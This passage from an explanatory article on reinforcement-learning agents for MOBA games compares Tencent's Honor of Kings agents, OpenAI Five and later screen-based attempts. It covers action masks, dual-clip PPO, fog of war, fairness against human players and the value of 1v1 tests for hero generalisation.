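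Ye and colleagues tested the mask in their 1v1 agent by comparing several versions of the agent on one hero, the marksman Di Renjie. The base version lacked the mask. It also lacked target attention, which helps the agent choose a unit to aim at, and the LSTM, which the designers included so that the agent could learn sequences of skills.

| Version | Win rate against the base version | Hours of training to converge |
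|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 80 |
| Base with action mask | 50.5% | 65 |
| Base with target attention | 75% | 90 |
| Base with LSTM | 73% | 100 |
| Full version | 90% | 80 |

The mask cut training time by about a fifth but left the agent no stronger. In Wei and colleagues' test, however, an agent without the mask got stuck playing poorly. Scale may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues trained on 18,000 processor cores and 48 graphics cards per hero, enough for the agent to spend many games trying useless actions and still find good ones. The two teams also used different versions of the environment, so this explanation is only a guess.

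All the versions in the table also played the same hero, Di Renjie, so the table shows what each component adds to controlling him, but not whether any of them makes it easier to switch to another hero.

### Choosing a target unit by attention

The number of units near a hero keeps changing as creeps arrive and die. An output that always meant "the third creep" would refer to a different creep from one moment to the next. Target attention instead bases the choice on each unit's properties. The network turns every unit into a list of numbers, called a key, which summarises features such as its type and health. It also turns the output of the LSTM into a list of the same length, called a query, which represents the kind of unit to aim at. The match between the query and each key determines the probability of aiming at that unit:

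p(t | a) = softmax( FC(h) · Kᵀ )

Here t is the target unit, h is the LSTM's output, FC is a layer that turns h into the query, K holds the keys of all the units, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. OpenAI Five also uses its encodings of individual units to choose a target.

This should help with a change of hero, because "an enemy with little health" is a useful description whichever hero is attacking. But the formula is meant to define the probability of t given the action a, and a doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The query depends only on the general situation, so the choice of unit cannot depend directly on which skill the agent has picked.

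### Treating the parts as independent

That gap results from a deliberate simplification that Ye and colleagues call the decoupling of control dependencies. The best direction for a skill depends on the skill, but modelling every such link is difficult, so they train each part of the action as if it were a separate choice.

Let π_old be the policy that generated the training data, π_new the updated policy, and Â the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent's usual play in that state. Without any limit on the size of the update, PPO maximises

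E[ (π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) Â ]

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With an action made of several parts a₁, a₂ and so on, Ye and colleagues maximise the sum

Σᵢ E[ (π_new(aᵢ | s) / π_old(aᵢ | s)) Â ]

Every part of an action receives the same advantage, whether or not it was responsible for the result. If a well-chosen skill misses because it was aimed in the wrong direction, training makes both the skill and the direction less likely. Over many games these errors should mostly average out, since the same skill will also be used with better directions.

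The sum also changes how far one update can move the policy. Suppose an action has five parts and the new policy makes each of them 10% more likely. The whole action becomes 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times as likely, which is outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Taken separately, each part has a ratio of 1.1, which is within the range, so training can keep raising its probability.

Ye and colleagues say that decoupling simplifies the network and leads the agent to try a wider variety of actions. But it also lets the agent combine parts that don't belong together. For example, a mage might be able to either throw a spell at an enemy to the east or dash away to the west. If the policy gives each plan a probability of one half but samples the skill and the direction independently, the mage will throw the spell west, where there is no enemy, a quarter of the time and dash east into the enemy another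 quarter. A mask can't prevent this, because both combinations are legal. The agent can avoid the problem by committing to one plan, and its success against professionals suggests that it usually did. Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison with an agent that chooses the direction after the skill, so it is unknown how much decoupling hurts play.

### Dual-clip PPO

Tencent's agents also use a modified version of PPO. Write ρ for the ratio π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s). Standard PPO maximises

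E[ min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ) ]

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Both OpenAI and Tencent set ε to 0.2.

For bad actions, the limit works in only one direction. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 and the current policy is ten times as likely to choose it as the policy that played the game, so the ratio ρ is 10. The two terms are −10 and −1.2, and the formula takes the smaller, −10. This term has no lower bound as ρ grows, so a few such samples can dominate an update and destabilize the policy. Large ratios are common when thousands of machines generate the data, because some games come from policies that are already out of date.

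Dual-clip PPO adds a floor when the advantage is negative:

E[ max( min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ), cÂ ) ]

Ye and colleagues set c = 3, which changes the result in the example from −10 to −3. Once ρ exceeds 3, the value stays constant, so the sample no longer affects the update.

Ye and colleagues say that this made training converge reliably, but they give no figure for its effect. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the second clip improved the rating of the 40-hero agent. Wei and colleagues found only a slight improvement in their smaller 1v1 experiments. This fits the explanation, since a smaller system probably produces fewer outdated games. Qu and colleagues later used agents trained with dual-clip PPO to generate their recorded games and as opponents at several skill levels.

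OpenAI kept the standard clip and tried to train on recent data. Its machines sent about half a minute of play at a time instead of waiting for a match to end, so the data was only a minute or two old when training used it. When Berner and colleagues deliberately delayed the data, the agent learned much more slowly.

### Whether other games have the same property

Wei and colleagues argue that changing the hero makes their environment unusual, because in most open environments actions keep the same meaning when the agent controls a different unit. Their examples include StarCraft, a football simulator and several sets of tasks for robot arms. They make an exception for one robotics environment that has seven different arms.

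The claim is too strong. In Atari games, the same joystick button fires a cannon in *Space Invaders*, launches the ball in *Breakout* and makes the character jump in *Montezuma's Revenge*. StarCraft units have their own abilities too. Even in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the simplified environment that Wei and colleagues cite, the actions that most units use to attack an enemy instead heal an ally when a medivac (a flying medical unit) takes them.

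MOBAs include many of these changes within one world. The transition function P_h differs between heroes mainly in what a few buttons do, while most of the game stays the same. A player who has learned to stay out of a turret's range doesn't have to learn it again for the next hero. Ye and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that playing a different hero is like playing a different game.

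Switching heroes tests more than whether a policy can adapt to actions that do new things. Heroes also differ in health, speed and attack range, so a policy may fail with an unfamiliar hero because it stood too close to the enemy, not because it misused a skill. A researcher could separate these causes by keeping the hero and swapping two of its skill buttons, which would change only what those buttons do and leave the hero as strong as before.

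### What the designers decide for the agent

Arguably, these agents never face the full problem, because their designers solve part of it for them. Masks specify which actions are available to each hero and which parameters go with each button. OpenAI Five also used scripts for item and ability decisions that depend heavily on the hero.

The scripts followed a fixed order for each hero's abilities and most of its items. One rule kept the hero stocked with consumable items such as healing potions, and another decided which six items the hero carried ready for use and which stayed in its backpack. OpenAI varied the ability and item orders during training so that the agent would cope with opponents who chose differently.

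OpenAI replies that most of the scripts remained for historical reasons. The project started with the network controlling a small set of actions and added more over time. Berner and colleagues accept that each addition raised the level the agent could eventually reach, but each also took engineering work and could disrupt training. An agent might try a new action a few times, do badly and learn never to use it, even in the rare situations where it helps. Some scripts were still in place when OpenAI Five was beating the best human teams, and its developers saw no reason to remove them.

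Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return at once. When OpenAI first replaced the script that controlled buyback with the network's own choice, the network used it badly. Every hero in the training games now misused buyback, so the agent began adapting the rest of its strategy to such games. OpenAI solved this by gradually raising the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback, from none to all. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

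Fixing the order of items and abilities is a good approach if the goal is to beat professionals. It is less suitable for testing how well an agent handles different heroes, because a good order is a large part of what a person has to learn about a new hero. Wei and colleagues also fixed both orders in their experiments and made them the same for the two sides, which keeps the contest fair but leaves these decisions out of the test.

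The masks are easier to defend. Players can see when a skill is on cooldown and read how to aim it in the game's description, so a mask with the same information gives the agent no unfair help. Some masks go further, such as the one Ye and colleagues based partly on the knowledge of experienced players. It stops the agent from trying to walk into obstacles, which a beginner would have to learn to avoid. Even a mask limited to what the game tells players leaves the agent less to work out when the hero changes. The agent still has to learn what each skill does and when to use it, but the designers have already specified which skills exist and what kind of aim each one needs.

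## What the agent cannot see, and how it copes

An agent that knows exactly what its hero's skills do can still be killed by an enemy it couldn't see. Researchers treat this as a partially observable decision problem. When the agent takes action a, the game moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), but the agent receives only an observation o′, which depends on s′ through a second function, O(o′ | s′). Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole position, a MOBA agent can receive the same observation in many different states, because a missing enemy could be anywhere in the fog.

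An agent that used only its latest observation could not tell an enemy who left a second ago from one who left a minute ago. It does better if it uses everything it has seen so far. An ideal player would keep a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state, and update it after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the game has changed since the last step. The factor O(o′ | s′) then lowers the probability of states that fit badly with the new observation. The symbol ∝ means the player rescales the results to add up to 1.

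A real match has far too many states for an agent to do this calculation. OpenAI Five instead uses an LSTM, which learns during training what is worth remembering.

### Hidden positions, intentions and missing inputs

The fog hides where enemies currently are, but a side can often find them by sending a hero to look or by placing a ward.

An enemy's intentions are harder to uncover, because even a player who could see the whole map wouldn't know whether a hero at the edge of the jungle was about to attack or retreat. Chess players, who see the whole board, have the same problem. In the formula, the opponent's way of playing is part of P, since the opponent's next move helps determine the next state. An agent that trains through self-play therefore learns to expect opponents who play like itself, and it may predict human players less accurately.

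The agent's designers may also leave out of its inputs information that a person can see on the screen. OpenAI described a case in June 2018. Sniper's Shrapnel spell damages enemies who stand in a certain area, which is visible on the screen, but OpenAI Five's inputs did not include this area until shortly before then. The agent still learned to walk out of the area, because it could see its health falling. It did not learn to avoid walking in, because its inputs gave no warning beforehand. The final version had an input for such areas on a small map of the hero's surroundings.

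### An enemy leaves the lane

A small example shows how quickly a missing enemy becomes a problem. Suppose that the map is 100 units wide and 100 units high, and that heroes move at 2 units per second. An enemy disappears from the centre of the map. After t seconds it could be anywhere within 2t units of that point, an area of

π(2t)² ≈ 12.6t²

| Seconds since the enemy disappeared | Greatest distance it could have moved | Share of the map it could be in |
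|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 units | 3% |
| 10 | 20 units | 13% |
| 20 | 40 units | 50% |
| 36 | 72 units | 100% |

When the time since an enemy hero was last seen doubles, the circle it could have reached quadruples in area, until the circle meets the edge of the map. Walls make the real area smaller, while a teleport can make it much larger within a few seconds.

The enemy is more likely to be in some parts of the circle than in others. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it went back to base, a 30% chance that it is killing monsters in the jungle, and a 30% chance that it is waiting beside the lane to attack. A teammate then walks through the jungle and finds nobody. The two remaining possibilities had a combined probability of 70%, so the chance of an ambush beside the lane rises from 30% to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

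This can change what the agent should do. In OpenAI Five's reward, landing the last hit on a creep was worth about 0.4 points in total, and dying subtracted 1 point. Suppose the agent can step forward and kill a creep, but an enemy in ambush would then certainly kill it. Ignoring what the enemy gains from the kill, stepping forward was worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points on average before the teammate checked the jungle. Afterwards it is worth 0.4 − 0.43 = −0.03 points, so the agent should stay back.

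### What OpenAI Five receives

The final OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each step. Berner and colleagues count 1,200 categorical values, such as the names of abilities, and 14,534 numbers. Most of them describe individual units, including each unit's position, movement speed and health over the last 16 steps.

When a creep goes into the fog, its entry disappears from the inputs. For an enemy hero, the inputs repeat what the agent's team last saw of it. They also show whether the hero is visible now and how long ago the team last saw it, so the network doesn't have to remember any of this. In the example above, the last known position is the centre of the circle, and the hero's speed and the time since it disappeared give the radius.

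The inputs also include a coarse map of 10 × 10 tiles, with the fraction of each tile that the team can see. This lets the network distinguish an empty part of the jungle from one the team cannot see.

OpenAI's designers worked out part of the agent's belief about one monster, Roshan, by hand. Roshan is a powerful neutral monster that comes back some time after a team kills it, and players know only a range of possible times. The agent received the earliest and latest of these times, along with one input for "definitely alive" and another for "definitely dead". Both inputs were off when Roshan could be either. Scripts also estimated a few things that the game does not show directly, such as whether a particular enemy was attacking the hero.

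In Dota 2 a team shares its vision, so the five copies of the network received almost the same inputs, except for a few details such as each unit's distance from the hero. If one hero saw an enemy, all five copies had the enemy's position at that step. Human teammates also share vision, but they have to notice the enemy on the map or hear about it from each other.

### How far back training can reach

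The LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. OpenAI had doubled it from 2,048 units on 26 August 2018, three days after the agent's defeats at The International. Each of the five copies kept its own memory.

A large memory is useful only if training teaches the network what to store in it. OpenAI trained the LSTM on samples of 16 steps, which is

16 × 0.133 = 2.1 seconds

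of play. Within a sample, training can trace a bad decision back to something the network failed to store a second earlier. It cannot trace the decision back to something the network failed to store a minute earlier, because that moment lies outside the sample. The agent's horizon of several minutes does not help here, since it determines how much future rewards count, not how far back training can correct the memory.

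The LSTM can still carry information for longer than two seconds. If a fact is always useful, such as which lane an enemy has been favouring, every sample helps train the network to keep it. A fact that becomes useful only much later is harder to learn to store. Inputs such as the time since a hero was last seen are valuable, probably because they supply long-term information that the LSTM might not have learned to keep.

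### Using hidden information during training

Some information that would be unfair to use during a match can still help in training. Agents that learn with PPO usually have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training subtracts this estimate from the actual result to get the advantage. Only the policy chooses actions during a match, so the value function can be given information hidden by the fog in training without giving the policy access to it in play.

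The ambush example shows why this could help. The chance of an ambush is 43%. Stepping forward earns 0.4 points if the enemy is away and loses 0.6 if it is waiting, while staying back earns 0. Suppose the agent currently steps forward half the time. A value function that isn't given the enemy's position predicts the overall average, −0.014, in both cases. One that is given the position predicts 0.2 when the enemy is away and −0.3 when it is waiting. The advantage of stepping forward is then as follows.

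| Value function | Enemy is away | Enemy is waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the enemy | +0.41 | −0.59 | −0.014 |
| Can see the enemy | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.014 |

The average is the same, so the agent learns to step forward less often with either version. But with the better-informed value function, individual results vary half as much, so training can find the right direction from fewer games. The policy still has to act without knowing where the enemy is.

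AlphaStar's value network received the full state of the game. Berner and colleagues report that this improved AlphaStar's training, and call the method a promising one to try in Dota 2. OpenAI Five's value function was instead an output of the same LSTM as its policy, so it received no information that the policy lacked.

Honor of Kings Arena makes the same method possible. Wei and colleagues include the states of enemy units in the environment's data even when those units are invisible to the agent's side. They suggest that this could help algorithms that learn from hindsight, and say that researchers should mask the hidden states when the policy plays. Researchers could also use the hidden positions as labels to train a network to predict where unseen enemies are. An agent that plays without the mask can detect enemy units through the fog, so papers that use this environment should state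 whether they applied the mask.

### Whether winning shows skill under fog

OpenAI Five's victories do not measure how well it handled hidden information. It may have been good at working out where its opponents were, or it may have fought so well that ambushes rarely mattered. Berner and colleagues ran experiments on the amount and age of the training data, the horizon, the rewards and the number of heroes, but they reported none in which they removed the LSTM, the record of when each hero was last seen, or the fog of war.

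Ye and colleagues ran the closest published test, comparing 1v1 agents with and without an LSTM. The agent with the LSTM was stronger, but perhaps only because it was better at using skills in sequence. The 1v1 map has no jungle, so an opponent has few places to hide.

To examine some of the information in its agent's memory, OpenAI trained small additional networks to predict from the LSTM's output whether the team would win and whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, two of the agent's heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. It fell to zero after OG's heroes arrived and chased them away. The example shows that the agent responded to the enemies once they had arrived, but not whether it had allowed for them beforehand.

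The same technique could test this. Researchers could train a small network to predict the positions of hidden enemies from the LSTM's output, and compare its predictions with simple guesses based on each enemy's last known position and speed. If the predictions were no better than the guesses, the agent would probably not be inferring much about hidden enemies. Another test would be to clear the LSTM's memory every few seconds and see how many more games the agent lost. To measure how much the fog matters overall, researchers could train a second agent that sees the whole map and play it against the first.

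### Is the contest with people fair?

The fog is the same for OpenAI Five and human players. But OpenAI Five got all of its permitted information at once, while people have to click around the map for it, so in practice more is hidden from people than from the agent.

OpenAI did not make the agent play from the screen because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering the screen image for every training game would have multiplied the computing power it needed. In June 2018, when it was training the agent on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), OpenAI estimated that this rendering would take thousands. Berner and colleagues note that human players also had a few small pieces of information that the agent's inputs left out.

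OpenAI's interface to the game did not reveal units in the fog. However, Berner and colleagues list the removal of some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018 and do not say what they were. The agent had played a team of commentators and the professional team Team Secret earlier that month, so those results may have depended on the removed observations. The victory over OG came eight months after the change.

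Speed is the other main complaint. OpenAI's agents became slower over time, from 67 milliseconds for the 1v1 bot to 80 for the 5v5 agent of June 2018 and 217 for the final system. The last figure follows from how the system worked. The game sent it information in groups of four frames, and then ran for another four frames while the network chose an action. The agent therefore responded between five and eight frames after a surprise. The average was

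6.5 frames / 30 frames per second = 217 milliseconds

The agent's reaction time is close to the usual human figure of 250 milliseconds, but that figure comes from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues say that people probably take longer in a real match of Dota 2. The agent also reacted at the same speed whatever was happening in the game, while a person may react late because they are looking at the wrong part of the map. OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, complained about the agent's reaction speed after the match. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) quotes him as saying that a machine that could "out-reflex" him again and again "doesn't sit well with me".

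In June 2018, ten months before the match with OG, OpenAI argued that such contests were relatively fair outside 1v1, because people had learned from the 1v1 bot and adapted to it, and dozens of professionals had used it for practice. It also reported that the 5v5 agent took only 150 to 170 actions per minute at that time, out of a theoretical maximum of 450. But a fast agent may still have an advantage over people who can adapt to it. Berner and colleagues report no match in which they slowed the agent down or limited its view to measure the effect. AlphaStar's camera view addressed part of this problem in StarCraft.

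### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best League of Legends team to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, under conditions that would have removed most of these advantages. Sheep Esports (2025) reports that the model would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and could not react or click faster than a human. Musk also wanted it to learn the game by reading and experimenting, without game-specific training. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* quotes his claim that Grok 5 was designed to play any game from the game's instructions.

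T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted, and a co-founder of Riot Games offered to discuss the match. Former professionals were sceptical. According to GameRevolution, one of them, Joedat Esfahani, wrote that this was "definitely not possible by 2026". The same article reports that Oriol Vinyals, lead author on the 2017 StarCraft II paper, suggested StarCraft instead, with the AI operating a mouse and keyboard.

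No report of the match is known as of early December 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as Grok 5's expected release date. But Allan (2026), in *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)*, was still writing about what Grok 4.7 could do on 22 September 2026, which suggests that Grok 5 was late.

A win under these terms would be more impressive than OpenAI Five's, because it would require the model to see and learn the game as people do. A loss would be hard to interpret, because it would be impossible to tell from the result alone whether the model had misread the screen, reacted too slowly, forgotten where enemies had gone or not known the game well enough.

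### MOBA-VL

Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a more modest attempt to play from the screen. In *MOBA-VL*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to commentate on MOBA matches from video, then tested whether it could also help to play Honor of Kings.

Models the size of MOBA-VL are too slow to choose every action in a live match, so MOBA-VL works with NitroGen, a smaller and faster Nvidia model that chooses actions from the latest screenshot at every step. MOBA-VL processes a new screenshot once every six steps and produces a set of numbers that NitroGen uses as guidance until the next update.

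The agent learned by imitating people. Zhong and colleagues recorded about 1,000 minutes of play, saving a screenshot and the player's mouse actions every 50 milliseconds. They used these recordings to train a second model to work out a player's actions from video, then applied it to about 24 hours of livestreams. After cleaning the data, they had more than 2,000 minutes for training, all with the hero Daji.

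The first test compared the agents' predictions with the actions of human players in recordings not used in training. The mean squared error was 0.0213 for MOBA-VL with NitroGen and 0.0275 for NitroGen alone. When MOBA-VL was replaced with Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built from, the error was 0.0272, so the commentary training seems to have taught the model something useful about play.

For the live test, the researchers trained each agent further on about 80 minutes of early-game video and had it play Daji against the game's own bots. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then watched the first 130 seconds of each match and gave scores out of 100.

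| Criterion | NitroGen alone | Qwen3.5-9B with NitroGen | MOBA-VL with NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying items | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| Upgrading skills | 40 | 38 | 66 |
| Smooth control | 45 | 37 | 40 |
| Movement | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| Timing of attacks | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Supporting teammates | 50 | 49 | 52 |
| Average | 37.17 | 39.33 | 45.50 |

Most of MOBA-VL's lead over the Qwen version comes from the criterion for upgrading skills. Without it, the averages are 41.4 and 39.6. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many matches the agents played or won, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

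The test is also weak evidence of how well the agent handles hidden information, because it covers only the first two minutes of a match that usually lasts 15 to 20. Both parts of the agent seem to work mainly from current screenshots, so it probably has little memory of an enemy who has disappeared. OpenAI Five, by contrast, received every hidden hero's last known position as an input, so its designers had already solved much of the problem that an agent playing from the screen must solve itself.

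## What 1v1 play isolates

A researcher can't tell from a 5v5 win rate alone why a team's performance changed. Suppose five agents win 80% of their matches, but only 60% after a researcher gives one of them a new hero. That agent may be playing the new hero badly, its teammates may have failed to adjust to a hero they had never played beside, or the new line-up may be weaker against the other side's heroes.

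The argument for using 1v1 matches instead runs as follows:

1. The agent still has to control a hero with its own abilities.
2. Fog still hides part of the map.
3. The opponent still responds to what the agent does.
4. There are no teammates to share the credit for a win, and there is little or no draft.
5. So if the win rate changes when a researcher changes one hero, the cause must be that hero or its match-up with the opponent.

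Ye and colleagues chose 1v1 because 5v5 depends more on the team's strategy than on how well any one agent controls its hero. The draft is certainly smaller in 1v1, but their other premises need more checking. Li and colleagues give 1.56 × 10^16 possible 5v5 line-ups for a roster of 113 heroes in Honor of Kings. In 1v1, the same roster allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairings, or 113 in formal matches, where both players use the same hero.

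### Heroes who need a team

A 1v1 match is a good test of hero control for only some heroes. According to Ye and colleagues, tanks and supports are unsuitable for 1v1 because they are mainly defensive, so players generally choose from the other four types.

Some abilities also have little use without teammates. In the 1v1 environment that Wei and colleagues built, the agent's own hero is the only friendly hero it can target. An agent could learn to heal itself with a support's skill but never learn when to heal someone else, though healing teammates is often the reason to pick that hero. A mage's stun is also more useful when a teammate can attack the stunned enemy.

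1v1 play has no team roles. It can test whether an agent that learned one mage can play another mage or a marksman, but not whether the agent can switch from leading a team's attack to protecting a teammate.

### Fog on a single lane

In Dota 2, 1v1 matches take place mostly in the middle lane. *OpenAI Five from a player's perspective*, a 2018 essay by a Dota 2 player, describes this mode as very close to a game of perfect information, because each player can usually see the other or has just seen them. The main exception is an enemy standing uphill, who soon becomes visible by attacking. This opinion is consistent with the layout of the map.

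OpenAI's 1v1 bot still used the fog of war to its advantage. Its hero, Shadow Fiend, has spells called razes that damage an area a fixed distance ahead. An opponent who owns a magic wand gains a charge on seeing an enemy cast a spell, and can later spend the charges to recover health and mana. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot learned to cast its razes from outside the opponent's vision, so the wand gained no charges. The developers didn't know about this rule until the professional player Sumail pointed out what the bot was doing. This is a clever use of hidden information, but it is a different skill from working out where a missing enemy has gone.

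Wei and colleagues found that 1v1 agents with an LSTM did better than agents without one. In both this test and a similar one by Ye and colleagues, the LSTM may have helped agents use skills in sequence, so the results don't show how much the fog of war matters.

### OpenAI's Shadow Fiend bot

OpenAI's work on 1v1 Dota shows how much a live opponent adds. The project began around the end of 2016, and one engineer spent about three months writing a rule-based bot. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor recalls that a reinforcement learning agent beat this bot after a week or two of work.

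In March 2017, OpenAI's first agent defeated bots but became confused against humans. The developers then randomised unit properties such as health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat humans. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the developers increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. Randomisation probably helped because self-play otherwise produces a narrow range of fights. An agent that sometimes faces an unusually fast or tough enemy has to learn to handle fights that two identical players would never reach. OpenAI gives no figures for an agent trained without randomisation over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from additional training.

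The next table shows the bot's progress in 2017. The ratings are matchmaking ratings, which the game calculates from a player's results.

| Date | Opponent | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Tester rated 1,500 (above 15% of players) | Beat the tester |
| 30 June | Tester rated 3,000 (above 58%) | Won most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional rated 7,500 (above 99.99%) | First win, barely |
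| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

The August games took place during The International, and Dendi, a former world champion, played on the main stage. The bot won 26 of the 27 August games in the table, but OpenAI kept changing it during the week. Sumail also played the previous day's version and won two of three games.

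OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which announced the win over Dendi, says the matches followed standard tournament rules. Under these rules, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018). Both players controlled Shadow Fiend, and according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*, this was the only kind of game the bot could play. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, had guessed this and noted that it helped the developers because the network had to understand only one character and the same policy could play both sides. The results therefore provide no evidence about switching heroes.

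### How players beat the bot

Pajkatt won a game against OpenAI's bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who could recover so much health so early in a game. OpenAI then added the early wand to the items that the bot and its opponents might buy in training.

Two days later, the developers found that a newer version was taking needless damage at the start of each game. Their semi-professional tester ran in to punish this apparent mistake and lost several times in a row. The bot had learned to look weak and then turn on an attacker. This worked against its own copies, but a careful player could decline to attack and keep the advantage. Arteezy was due in three hours, so OpenAI combined two networks, using Monday's version for the first wave of creeps and the newer one after that. Meanwhile,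 further self-play taught the new version to deal with the trick.

OpenAI also let people at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. They found three methods that worked:

- **Creep pulling:** the player gets the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appear, and leads a growing crowd of them around the map. The bot's tower eventually falls.
- **Early speed:** two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, let the player catch the bot and get the first of the two kills needed to win.
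- **Early razes:** the player lands three to five razes in quick succession at level 1 and kills the bot.

Creep pulling and the unusual items probably put the bot in situations it had rarely or never met in training. Landing the razes was simply skilful play, and several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. Sahni (2018) points out that OpenAI's agents didn't learn during their matches with people, so a trick that worked once could keep working. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had known clever strategies could beat its 1v1 bot.

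Pajkatt's win both supports and qualifies the argument for 1v1. With one hero on each side, the developers could identify the cause from a single game, which would have been much harder with ten heroes and all their items. But the heroes hadn't changed, and an item was enough to turn a win into a loss for the bot, so a researcher measuring the effect of a hero has to control the items too.

### Rewarding only the win

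OpenAI trained a 1v1 agent on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, rewarding it only for wins and losses. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best 1v1 bot. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway through training.

If these ratings use the same scale as OpenAI's later ones, a 20-point gap means the stronger bot would win well over 90% of games. But the rating of 90 belongs to the best bot OpenAI had built, not to one from a matched training run, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

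Learning from wins alone is easier in 1v1 than in most MOBA matches because a game can end within ten minutes and no teammate can win it for an agent that played badly. OpenAI's later 5v5 experiment, which also rewarded only wins, still produced a competent agent, so this kind of learning doesn't require a short match or a single hero.

In creep blocking, a player walks in front of their own creeps at the start of a game to slow them down, so that the two sides' creeps meet closer to that player's tower. OpenAI trained its 1v1 bot's creep blocking separately, with its own reward, because it happens before the opponent appears. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Y Combinator in November 2017 that he had trained a network to imitate creep blocking in recorded human games, and that a colleague then improved it with reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's announcement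 that August that the bot had learned from scratch, without imitation learning.

Creep blocking turned out not to need special training, at least in 2v2. An OpenAI employee left a 2v2 agent training while on vacation and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so. OpenAI doesn't report whether a 1v1 agent would learn it the same way.

### Tencent's eight heroes

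Tencent's 1v1 agent covered more heroes than OpenAI's. In 2019, Ye and colleagues tested it in best-of-five matches against five professionals, each playing a hero they specialised in. They also let the public play against eight of its heroes at ChinaJoy, a games fair in Shanghai, from 2 to 5 August. Entrants needed a rank in the game, and each winner received a smartphone worth $600.

| Hero | Type | Match against a professional | Public games | Public games won |
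|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaochan | Mage | 3–0 | 445 | 445 (100%) |
| Di Renjie | Marksman | 3–0 | 264 | 264 (100%) |
| Luna | Warrior and mage | 3–0 | 260 | 260 (100%) |
| Hua Mulan | Warrior | 3–0 | 256 | 256 (100%) |
| Han Xin | Assassin | 3–1 | 221 | 220 (99.55%) |
| Luban | Marksman | – | 354 | 354 (100%) |
| Sun Wukong | Assassin | – | 221 | 219 (99.09%) |
| Hou Yi | Marksman | – | 79 | 78 (98.70%) |
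| **Total** | | **15–1** | **2,100** | **2,096 (99.81%)** |

Four of the agent's five losses came with assassins. A fragile hero who depends on short bursts of damage may give a human more chances, but five losses are too few to be sure.

Tencent's agent also seems to have been harder to trick than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because of the rules. An Honor of Kings match continues until one side destroys the other's base, so the agent can recover from an early mistake. In 1v1 Dota 2, a single death brings the opponent halfway to winning.

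Ye and colleagues trained the agent separately for each hero, using the same kind of network and the same rewards. Their results show that one training method works for four types of hero, but not that a network trained on Diaochan can also play Hua Mulan.

### Twenty heroes against twenty

In Honor of Kings Arena, Wei and colleagues study that question experimentally. They treat each of the 400 hero pairings as a separate task and arrange the tasks in a grid, with a row for each target hero and a column for each opponent hero.

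Suppose that an agent has trained only on Diaochan against Diaochan. The other 399 tasks then fall into these groups:

| What changes | Number of tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent hero | 19 | Whether the agent can use familiar abilities against an unfamiliar enemy |
| Only the target hero | 19 | Whether it can use unfamiliar abilities against a familiar enemy |
| Both heroes | 19 × 19 = 361 | Whether it can do both at once |

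The observation has the same format in all 400 tasks, so researchers can run one network on every task. Most of the values describe features of every match, such as health, positions, creeps and turrets. A few are specific to a hero, including 11 for Diaochan's skills and 7 for the phases of Luna's normal attack. An agent trained only on Diaochan has not learned to use Luna's values, even though its input has a place for them. When it plays Luna badly, the cause may be unfamiliar inputs as well as unfamiliar actions.

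Wei and colleagues acknowledge that 3v3 and 5v5 are more popular. They left both out because cooperation between heroes would complicate the tests and make it hard to compare how well different models generalise, and because they considered cooperation a separate subject. The number of line-ups is another good reason. With 20 heroes and no repeats, 5v5 has

C(20, 5) × C(15, 5) = 15,504 × 3,003 = 46,558,512

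line-ups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k heroes from n. A researcher can test all 400 pairings in 1v1, but in 5v5 would have to settle for a tiny sample.

### Separating skill from the match-up

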